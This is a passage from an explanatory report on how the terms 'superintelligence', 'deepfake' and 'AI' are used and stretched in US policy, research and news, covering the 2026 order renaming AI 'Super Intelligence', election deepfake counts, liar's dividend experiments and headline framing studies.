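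The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses nearly the same idea. It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The words "significantly" and "essentially" leave some room for argument about borderline cases, but the full description clearly excludes spam filters and chatbots that write emails.

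Meta, the owner of Facebook, loosened the meaning of "superintelligence". In a letter of July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their goals, make things and be better friends, probably through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasted this with companies that he thought wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating work. He mentioned new safety concerns but did not specify how capable a personal superintelligence must be, and a reader might easily take the phrase to mean a very good assistant.

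Meta's own staff still use "superintelligence" in the older sense. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, *Newsweek*, 6 December). The figure is rhetorical, since there is no unit for measuring how many times smarter a machine is, but Wang clearly means something other than a pair of glasses. Someone who followed only Meta's announcements could reasonably wonder why the company wants to give everyone something its chief AI officer fears.

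### How "Super Intelligence" became a government word

President Donald Trump announced on 22 September 2026, during a visit to the United Nations General Assembly, that official documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). In a poll of his followers on Truth Social, his social network, "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The poll is poor evidence of what the public wants, because Trump's followers chose whether to vote and "artificial intelligence" was not an option.

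The clash with the existing meaning was obvious from the start. On 23 September, six days before the order, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) explained that the term already described hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on such machines the same day, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

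Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes keep their wording, and agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of the change on the small website Inside the Suits, quotes a further clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". The order sets no deadline for agencies to finish switching.

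The order defines the new term using an existing statute's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Under this definition, a spam filter and a program that ranks loan applicants both count as Super Intelligence. The order therefore applies a term that had a narrow meaning in the field to a very broad legal category.

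The definition is supposed to be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft legislation that would define Super Intelligence and consider changes to the legal definition of AI. It is unclear whether he met the deadline, because the order required him to send the draft to the president, not to publish it. Eight days after the deadline, Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the meaning of the term.

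Wiley Rein expects any new definition to build on a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to the firm, the speech covered economic growth, model testing, cybersecurity and the case against new international institutions. None of those topics determines how capable a system must be to count as "super". If Congress adopted a capability threshold, "superintelligence" would move back towards Bostrom's meaning and no longer cover spam filters.

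### The administration's reasons

Trump's main objection is to the word "artificial". *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes him telling the UN that it "makes intelligence fake" and adding, "It's not fake. It's actually amazing." He is confusing two senses of the word, which can mean made by people, as in artificial light, or imitation, as in artificial flowers. McCarthy and his colleagues plainly had something like the first sense in mind in 1955, since they hoped to make machines do things that people would call intelligent. But Trump isn't the only person to hear the second sense, and a name that suggests imitation does have a drawback.

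The order gives a different reason, that current abilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use. A White House fact sheet adds, according to Stanciuc, that the old name suggests tools that merely copy human thinking. The argument has some merit, since the old name is more than 70 years old. But it concerns the most advanced systems, while the order renames everything. The administration could have chosen a new name for those systems and kept the old one for the rest.

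Guy Zidkia, chief executive of mylo AI, offers a milder defence in *Newsweek*, where he says the new name acknowledges the direction in which the industry is already moving. That would be a good reason to adopt the name once systems get there, but using it now presents a forecast as a description of existing systems. Some experts cited in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) similarly call the term more aspirational than accurate.

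Linguists have written little about the change. In *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, Thorne (2026) asks whether technical labels should rest on consensus or decree, then prints ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to the question of which term they preferred. These answers are no substitute for a linguist's judgement, although ChatGPT's makes the sensible point that the new name can make a prediction sound like a present fact. The history of English favours consensus, since speakers adopt names they find useful and governments directly control only the wording of their own documents.

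The lexicographer Bryan Garner calls a word "skunked" when its meaning is in dispute and any use of it will distract some of the audience. Careful writers then avoid the word in both its old and new senses. "Superintelligence" could become skunked if the government's usage spreads far enough to cause doubt without replacing the older meaning.

### Who has adopted it

Agencies have mostly complied, though slowly and unevenly. On 2 October, when the order appeared in the Federal Register, Inside the Suits found that the government site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". On 8 October, Trump declared that anyone who said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY", while his own White House still used the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which cited Axios. By 29 October, AI.gov called itself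 "SI.gov" and had dropped "AI". The White House menu had also changed, although one link still read "AI.Gov".

Giella found both "AI" and "Super Intelligence" on government pages in December. The State Department describes Pax Silica, its programme on the supply chain for AI, as its main effort on Super Intelligence, but uses "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. Scientists may well have chosen those names before the order, but the mixed usage will still confuse readers who think the two terms refer to two technologies.

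The White House fact sheet also applies the name retroactively. It refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the order, and to the previous administration's "SI policies". Anyone searching for those documents under these names may not find them, or may conclude that the last administration had a policy on machines smarter than people.

On 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", whatever name the federal government preferred. On 1 December, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that from the new year lawmakers would not call AI "SI" unless they meant a frontier LLM "close to" or at the level of superintelligence. His exception roughly keeps the older meaning of the term. It is narrower than Bostrom's definition because it covers only LLMs, but looser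 because it includes systems that are only close to superintelligence, and nobody has said how to measure "close".

A few business leaders have adopted the new name voluntarily. Michael Dell, of the computer maker Dell, titled a product announcement "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after the order. Elon Musk wrote on X that "Super Intelligence (fka AI) is now acing accounting tests". Passing accounting tests is a real ability, but far short of exceeding humans in virtually all domains. Musk's post also shows how the new name can carry the older meaning, because "Super Intelligence" passing an exam sounds like a larger event than a chatbot passing one.

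According to Stanciuc, Trump also posted a two-page document signed by him and six technology executives, including Musk, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Its heading says the era of superintelligence has begun. Only 14 months earlier, Zuckerberg had written that superintelligence was in sight.

The news media have mostly kept the term "artificial intelligence". In a November interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, Trump spoke of "SI, as I call it", but the interviewer kept saying "AI". On 28 November, the day the new legal definition was due, Trump complained that Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial intelligence", and claimed that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the new term mandatory. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) notes that the commission oversees financial markets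 and that the order does not apply to private news organisations.

The only figures on whether the public has adopted the new name come from the same article. The CNN analyst Harry Enten found that over the previous month, more people in every US state had searched Google for "artificial intelligence" than for "super intelligence". The old name is therefore still the usual one, at least among people who type it out. The searches don't show what people think the new name means, since some who searched for "super intelligence" may have wanted to read about the order, and others about machines that might take over the world.

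### What the name does to a warning

The Sanders and Casar bill is the clearest case. It would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause work on advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). In early December Sanders called AI a national emergency and again urged Congress to ban superintelligence.

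Trump wrote on 6 November that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and would work with states that wanted to become rich "by having them", apparently meaning data centres. "Ban superintelligence" and "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" may not be opposite answers to the same question, because Sanders wants to stop a kind of machine that does not yet exist, while Trump's sentence covers everything from chatbots to satnavs. The two men probably also disagree about the machine Sanders has in mind, but we cannot establish that from these sentences, and a voter who reads only the headlines would have no way to tell.

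The government now uses "superintelligence" for things as ordinary as spam filters, so a call to ban superintelligence can mislead listeners in several ways. A listener who knows the official meaning may think campaigners want to abolish all AI and dismiss them as cranks. Another may reason that superintelligence is already running on government websites and that nothing terrible has happened. Both would underestimate the danger the campaigners are describing. A third, having heard that superintelligence could end humanity and that the Energy Department is giving out awards for it, may be needlessly frightened, believing the danger is closer than it is.

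In print, spelling is meant to keep the meanings apart. The industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalised words. People can't hear the difference in a speech or on television, and headlines often capitalise every word anyway. Even careful writers don't always keep the distinction. The introduction to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals published the day after the order, spells the government's term "superintelligence", as does *Newsweek*'s account of what agencies must now say. Dickey, a lawyer, sees companies' practical problem as managing two vocabularies that refer to the same systems in some settings and perhaps not in others. Her readers can write a glossary to help with this, but people listening to a campaign speech can't.

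Trump's own remarks mix the senses. "Sometimes it might be too super", he said on 4 December. "We have to be a little bit careful with that." People don't have this worry about a spam filter, so his caution makes sense only if the word still carries some of the meaning that the order's definition removed. Listeners who hear that meaning have understood him correctly.

The renaming may do little harm. Most Americans outside the federal government still say "AI", and campaigners can avoid the ambiguity by describing the machine they fear instead of naming it, as nablatheta's pollster did with "AGI". The renaming might even help campaigners, because warnings that later systems could escape control may sound less like science fiction if officials already call today's systems super. No one appears to have measured any of these effects. Enten cited a poll that put approval of Trump's handling of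 AI at 30%, but that figure covers everything he has done about AI, so it doesn't show the effect of the name.

An experiment would have been easiest before 29 September, when pollsters could have recorded what people understood by "superintelligence" without the influence of the government's usage. Surveys from that time exist, including one that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement. If pollsters now repeat one of those questions word for word and get different answers, they can no longer assume that people have changed their minds, because people may understand the word differently.

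## What counts as a deepfake, and what follows when the word is stretched?

The word "deepfake" spread from a Reddit community to newspapers, fact-checkers and researchers, who widened its meaning. It now covers so many things that readers cannot interpret a count of deepfakes, or a poll about fear of them, without knowing which kind the counters or pollsters meant.

### From face swaps to any fake

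"Deepfake" combines "deep learning", a form of machine learning, with "fake". In November 2017 a Reddit user posted pornography made by using deep-learning software to swap in people's faces without their consent. According to *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025), Reddit closed the forum for such videos in February 2018. At that point the word referred narrowly to using AI to put a real person's face where it had never been, in a way that harmed that person.

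Journalists soon used "deepfake" more widely. Paris and Donovan, in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society, define a deepfake as a video altered with machine learning to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces". Their definition doesn't require pornography or harm, and they say the public picked up the broader usage from the news media. By May 2018, The Verge had warned, in an article that the website techyes reproduces, that if people used "deepfake" too loosely, liars would adopt the word to discredit evidence they disliked, as had arguably happened with "fake news". Hany Farid, an expert in digital forensics, told The Verge he was more worried about authentic recordings than about fakes.

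Specialists still disagree about what "deepfake" means. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, found four usages among journalists and researchers. Some mean only non-consensual images of people. Others mean any believable AI depiction of a person or event. Others include any use of AI to portray a person, even with permission. The broadest usage covers everything generative AI produces, even a picture of a sunset.

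Academic papers mostly stay close to the original meaning. Liu and colleagues examined 826 of them and found a stated or implied definition in 659. About 95% of those definitions described transferring one person's identity to another, and about 95% described an intent to deceive. Only 6% included wholly invented people. An LLM classified the papers, and the researchers hand-checked the 120 where its reasoning contradicted its answer. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

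Outside universities, people use "deepfake" much more broadly. In October 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories put the tag "deepfakes" on *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), an article about an AI clip of a rescue that never happened. Fortune (2025) used the word to categorize a story about AI videos in which invented Filipinos gave opinions on their vice-president's impeachment, although the article pointed out that the videos impersonated nobody.

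### Four things under one word

Much of the confusion disappears if people separate the cases by what someone actually did.

| Kind | What someone did | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fake of a real person | Used AI to make or alter the face, voice or body of someone who exists | US Vice President JD Vance saying "things are bad" (September 2026) | Look for a watermark or signs of AI, and for the original footage |
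| Cheapfake | Cut, slowed or relabelled real footage, or used a lookalike | Indian politician Rahul Gandhi appearing to predict his opponent's victory (2024) | Find the original footage |
| Wholly synthetic scene | Used AI to invent the people and the event | The bear rescue (October 2026) | Look for a watermark or signs of AI; no original exists |
| Real footage called fake | Denied a genuine recording | President Trump on a video of items thrown from the White House (September 2025) | Confirm who filmed it, where and when |

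Paris and Donovan coined "cheap fake" to make the point that successful deception has never needed advanced technology. In Gandhi's case, an editor just removed the word "not". Software that looks for traces of AI will find none in such a clip, and a viewer who has learned to look for odd hands or flickering faces will see nothing unusual.

Fact-checkers could tell that the bear video was made with OpenAI's software because it contained a SynthID watermark, a hidden signal that some AI tools add to their output. But a clip without a watermark may still be fake, because other AI tools don't add one and cheapfakes never have one. According to Lead Stories, in *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026), the Vance video was also AI-generated, but he really had asked for "another chance" at a summit. Someone who heard only that the clip was a deepfake might wrongly conclude that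 he never said it.

Whether a video is a deepfake is separate from whether its maker discloses the use of AI. In August 2025 a meme account posted a video of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with a watermark reading "parody 100% made with AI". According to the blog evolveordissolve, the television anchor Chris Cuomo thought it was real, and she told him it was a deepfake. By most definitions she was right, since it showed a real person saying things she hadn't said. In Indonesia a political party used AI in 2024 to show the former president Suharto endorsing its candidate. He had died in 2008, so few viewers can have thought he had recorded the message. An "AI-generated" label would be accurate on both videos and on a fraudster's fake phone call from your bank, so the label alone wouldn't help you identify the fraud.

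### Who knows the word, and who can spot a fake

Most people say they know the word "deepfake". In February 2026 the polling company Kantar surveyed 3,000 adults in the United States, Britain and Brazil for Veriff, which sells identity checks and so benefits when people worry about fakes. According to Tarre (2026), in *Britons no better than Americans at spotting deepfakes*, 74% of British adults under 65 were familiar with the term. Familiarity was 67% in Brazil and 63% in the United States, according to BriefGlance's *Americans Struggle to Detect Deepfakes Despite High Awareness, Veriff Report Finds*.

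More people may know about deepfake technology than know the word "deepfake". In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) asked Americans whether they had heard of algorithms that produce fake video. The share who had rose from 78% in February 2021 to 92% in November 2022, though some of the rise may reflect who answered, since the two groups came from different online panels. Over three years later, only 63% of another American sample knew the word.

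Pollsters seldom ask people what they think "deepfake" covers, which is a serious gap. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a survey of 1,403 British adults, calls the word a catch-all term and reports that 90% were concerned about deepfakes and about 15% had seen harmful ones. As in polls about "AI", these totals combine answers from people who mean different things by the word, from face swaps alone to any AI-made clip.

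People detect fakes only slightly better than chance. In Veriff's test, 53% of British respondents scored above chance and 32% below. If everyone had been guessing, the two groups would have been roughly equal, so some respondents could tell real from fake. Americans averaged 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. If 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score, this is equivalent to getting about 53 or 54 of every 100 two-way choices right. In one pair of videos of women, 70% of Americans took the fake for the real one, although that pair may have been unusually hard. Respondents who knew the word "deepfake" were better at detection in the United States and Brazil, but not in Britain.

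There is little good evidence that the public is overconfident about spotting deepfakes, though companies that sell deepfake detection often say so. BriefGlance describes a growing gap between confidence and ability, but it reports that 7% of Americans were overconfident and at high risk of fraud. Most respondents in *Behind the Deepfake* doubted that they could spot a deepfake. They judged their own ability more accurately than the many people who say they understand AI but can't explain how a chatbot answers.

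Outside a test, viewers may not look for technical flaws. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a tweet carrying an AI-made recording about the war in Sudan. Distrust of the source appeared in 37% of the comments and support for the recording's subject in 15.1%, while only 10.3% mentioned the use of AI. People who reject a fake because they dislike whoever posted it will reject a genuine recording for the same reason. The study covered one tweet, and people who comment aren't typical of those who only watch, but it suggests that teaching the public to examine faces and hands would change fewer minds than its advocates hope.

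### Do deepfakes swamp elections?

Before 2024, when more than half the world's population lived in places holding major elections, many commentators predicted a "deepfake deluge". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University tested the prediction that year in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every case of AI use in elections worldwide that the magazine *WIRED* had collected, and assessed whether its maker meant to deceive and what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

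Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. They included parodies, unintended chatbot errors and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice at meetings with voters. A Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have produced the equivalent of each of the other 39 for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the collection turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams using politicians' faces. Without them, 35 of the 74 political cases were deceptive.

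Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, which found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI fakes in the misinformation it recorded about the 2024 US election. They argue that misinformation succeeds mainly with people who already agree with it, so cheaper production makes little difference. Their cost estimates are their own judgements, and a cheap substitute may be less convincing than the AI version. They accept that *WIRED* may have missed many cases.

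Other researchers got different totals, which shows how much depends on the definition and on where people look.

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan, from *WIRED* | AI use in elections worldwide, 2024 | 78 |
| German Marshall Fund | Deepfakes related to 2024 elections worldwide, from September 2023 | 133 |
| International Panel on the Information Environment | Deceptive AI election content in 50 countries, 2024 | 215 |
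| Postiglione and colleagues | Deepfakes on social media around the US presidential election, May to December 2024 | 231 |

The third figure comes from CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* and the last from *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, by Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues. They can't both be close to complete, since one team found more cases in a single country than another found in fifty. But even the largest total is tiny beside the number of political posts people saw in 2024, and nobody has shown that a large number of cases went unrecorded.

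Comparable worldwide totals for 2025 are lacking, but there were individual cases. In October, Ireland's national broadcaster, RTÉ, reported that deepfake videos were targeting the country's presidential election. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI political video, cites this report among several with similar headlines.

In the 2026 US midterms, by contrast, campaigns themselves paid to show AI material. Franz and Ridout (2026) published *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* in early October. By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 such ads and $137 million in spending. After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle and that 90% of the ads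 came from Republican-affiliated groups.

The 3,000-fold rise implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on such ads in 2024, so almost any later spending would have looked like an alarmingly large increase. The early-October figures work out at about $470,000 an ad, far more than AI video costs to make, so most of the money must have gone on showing the ads. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution is the expensive part.

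Not all of these campaign ads are deepfakes in the strict sense, though Raw Story's headline, *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), uses the word. The Wesleyan researchers counted ads that used AI-generated material, even if it was as minor as an invented street scene. Others were plainly fakes of real people. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the *New York Times* on ads that placed opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton, and Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) lists a board game with a "Death to America" card among the invented details. More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

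AI fakes are no longer rare in elections, at least in American political advertising. Unlike Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis for 2024, the published totals don't separate deceptive ads from harmless ones. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the effect on voters was still unknown ten days before polling day. Calling elections "swamped" by AI fakes would require evidence of both how many ads are deceptive and how they affect voters.

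### How the liar's dividend is supposed to work

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend in 2019. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains how it works. Once people know that AI can produce realistic fakes, a politician can claim that AI made a damaging but genuine recording. Some listeners believe the excuse or feel unsure, so the politician keeps support they would otherwise have lost. Loose use of "deepfake" could plausibly help the liar by making fakes seem more common than they are, but the experiments below don't test this.

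Schiff and colleagues ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or claimed that the story was false. The claim either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more ("informational uncertainty") or blamed political opponents ("oppositional rallying"). The researchers invented these replies and told participants so afterwards. They measured support by asking whether people would back, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

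Two of the experiments compared text with video, and the second was an exact repeat of the first. The table shows the gain in support compared with silence, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. Political psychologists usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Experiment | Scandal shown as | Uncertainty claim | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
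| February 2021 (2,503 people) | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| November 2022 (4,432 people) | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No clear gain | 0.14 |

False denials helped politicians when the scandal was reported in writing. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal with no reply said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed. When the evidence was video, the denials failed in three of four tests, and the one success came just after the 2022 midterms, when party feeling was high. Calling a real video a deepfake was thus the least successful version of the tactic, although deepfakes had prompted Chesney and Citron's worry.

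Another of the five experiments suggests that the dividend may be less novel than its name implies. It compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a simple denial that didn't mention misinformation. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its 0.06 lead over the simple denial, which politicians have always been able to use, could be due to chance. To show that deepfakes make lying more effective, researchers would need to tell a random half of the participants about deepfakes before the scandal and see whether the same lie then worked better on them, which these experiments didn't do.

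The results on belief and trust were mixed. Three of the experiments found no clear change in whether people believed the scandal. In another, which used a more precise question, belief fell from 44% to about 36%. General trust in the media didn't fall compared with silence. A fact-check rejecting the politician's claim eliminated the gain in support, but the gain in that experiment was only 0.08 to begin with.

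All of this predates the AI video tools now in common use. A newer German experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people genuine clips of one of two American state politicians slurring their words and asked them to imagine that social media posts called the speaker drunk. Half then read a false claim that the clip was a deepfake, and the other half read an apology. People who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 among those who read the apology.

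That is a large gap, but the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for being drunk at work probably lowers anyone's rating, so the apology may explain as much of the gap as the lie does. The participants, mostly students, didn't know the politicians and took part in early 2024. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the effect came from people believing that the video was fake. Viewers did become less sure that it was real, though. For one of the two clips, the average viewer was about "undecided" on whether someone had manipulated it, even after reading an apology in which the politician admitted it was real.

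Politicians were dismissing damaging images as fake before most people had heard of deepfakes. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". Politicians can now blame AI instead. According to an Associated Press report that *CivicBench* cites, Trump said in September 2025 that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI, after his team had indicated that it was real.

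A French case is less clear. After riots on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated imagery of the unrest. In *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, Popular AI (2026) criticizes him for not identifying any of the images. He may have been right about some, but nobody could check without knowing which ones he meant, and his remark could cast doubt on genuine footage as well.

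People can also doubt real footage when the person on screen hasn't called it fake. During the 2026 Iran war, people mistook a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Liar's dividend*. In Gabon, the claim that a genuine video of the president was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts fear American voters will start to doubt real footage too. Surveys that ask only whether people fall for fakes can't measure this doubt. They would need to include genuine clips and record how often people reject them.

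### Which harms the broad word hides or inflates

Most documented victims of deepfakes are women and girls whose faces someone has put into sexual images. A discussion that also covers attack ads and images of bears can easily overlook them. Paris (2019), in *The deeper danger of deepfakes*, urged readers to worry less about politicians and more about powerless people, because anyone with photos online can become a target. A schoolgirl doesn't have a politician's press office to deny a fake or reporters who will print the denial. Neither a denial nor teaching people to detect fakes would help her much anyway, because the image humiliates her even if everybody knows it is false.

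Kapoor and Narayanan make the same distinction, limiting their argument to political misinformation and calling non-consensual images of people and child sexual abuse material real dangers. Repeating only their headline, that half of the "deepfakes" weren't deceptive, could give the impression that the danger of deepfakes in general is overblown.

Limiting "deepfake" to AI-made material would fix part of the problem but exclude some fakes that do similar harm. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate with ordinary editing software wouldn't have made a deepfake, though she is hurt in much the same way. "Fake sexual image made without consent" covers both cases because it describes the harm. For elections, the better distinction is whether the material is deceptive, whatever tool its maker used. Legislators who write deepfake statutes also have to choose whether to define deepfakes by technique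 or by harm.

Using the word broadly also makes the danger to elections look larger, since openly AI-made ads, parodies and dubbed speeches all count as deepfakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that focusing on AI in elections can divert attention from other harms, and that alarm about it could reduce trust in democracy. Both effects are hard to measure.

Daepp and colleagues offer some evidence of misdirected effort. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around both countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants. Those who worked to counter propaganda had prepared for deceptive fakes of candidates but saw few. Indian campaigns mostly used AI openly, to reach voters and make memes. Interviewees in both places described a different misuse, in which propagandists have AI reword one message many times so that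 it looks like the independent opinions of many people. Such posts contain no fake face or voice, so a system built to catch deepfakes will miss them.

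## How do news reports describe AI, and does the wording change opinion?

Journalists helped to stretch the word "deepfake", and they use "AI" just as loosely. The evidence for this loose wording is much better than the evidence that it changes public opinion, though critics often assume that it distorts what people think. Content analysis, in which researchers collect news stories and sort them by set rules, can show how journalists describe AI. Researchers need experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a text, to test whether the description changes opinions.

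### Danger in the headlines

In early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, British headlines about AI warned of danger more often than they explained the technology. In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 UK news headlines from January to May by theme.

| Theme | Headlines | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% | "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" |
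| Explanation | 173 | 26% | "ChatGPT set for upgrade to turn words into video" |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% | "The AI doctor that gives you better advice than a GP" |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% | "Cleverest chatbot flunks French philosophy exam" |
| Journalist's experiment | 28 | 4% | "I made ChatGPT my secretary for a week" |
| Humour | 24 | 4% | "ChatGPT wrote the 'UK's next Eurovision song'" |
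| Unclassified | 32 | 5% | "Me, myself and AI" |

The "impending danger" theme includes both forecasts of job losses and Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", so the 37% doesn't measure coverage of extinction alone. "Negative capabilities" mostly covers failures that had already happened, such as ChatGPT's false claim that a mayor had gone to prison for bribery. By this count, warnings about what AI might do outnumbered reports of its failures by about three to one. The sorting depends on two researchers' judgement, and headlines are often more dramatic than their articles.

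The number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found a similar surge in 5,846 English-language articles from the year centred on ChatGPT's launch. Media attention rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, and journalists associated AI more closely with danger.

Later evidence is more mixed. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a large study of headlines around the world, most of which were neutral in tone. Among the rest, negative headlines outnumbered positive ones, and they made up about 24% of all headlines in richer countries. That is lower than Roe and Perkins's 37%, but a headline can warn of danger in a neutral tone, so the two figures don't establish a decline. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* wrote most often about the technology's effects on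 society and the economy. Dramatic comparisons persist, however. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers that all commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

### Which AI the story is about

Few news articles about AI are mainly about chatbots. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) analysed 18,032 articles published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 English-language outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. About 9% were mainly about large language models (LLMs). Of those, 82.5% mentioned ChatGPT, 15.7% mentioned Google's Bard or Gemini, and 2.5% mentioned Claude.

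Articles in the other 91% may still have named a system, since an article about driverless cars can be specific without mentioning an LLM. Researchers do not seem to have counted how often an article says "AI" without naming any system. The dominance of ChatGPT may help explain why Americans told Pew that chatbots were the first kind of AI they thought of. The brand shares are probably out of date, because the sample ends in 2024.

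One of Roe and Perkins's examples, from *The Telegraph*, shows how broadly a short headline can use "AI". It begins, "AI threatens 'significant harm', admits chatbot boss", and the line below reports that the head of OpenAI has urged US senators to regulate artificial intelligence because of a risk of catastrophe. Sam Altman, the "boss" in the headline, testified to the Senate in May 2023 and proposed licences for AI models above a certain level of capability.

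| Words in the headline | What they refer to |
|---|---|
| "AI threatens" | Unclear; the headline doesn't specify the system, the victims or the date |
| "chatbot boss" | ChatGPT, a product already on sale |
| "regulate artificial intelligence" | Mainly the most capable models, for which Altman wanted licences |
| "risk of catastrophe" | Systems more capable than the chatbots of the time |

A reader could easily conclude that ChatGPT was about to cause a catastrophe, or that Altman wanted the government to license even simple AI such as spam filters. The headline "OpenAI boss asks senators to license the most powerful AI models" would have avoided both mistakes, though it might have drawn fewer clicks.

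Readers also connect headlines that use the word "AI". Among the alarmist headlines that the Columbia Journalism Review collected, one reported that Microsoft's new "ChatGPT AI" was sending people "unhinged" messages, and another that the "Godfather of AI" thought AI could kill humans. Someone who saw both might reasonably suppose that the chatbot was the AI that could kill humans.

### Present harms and extinction in one story

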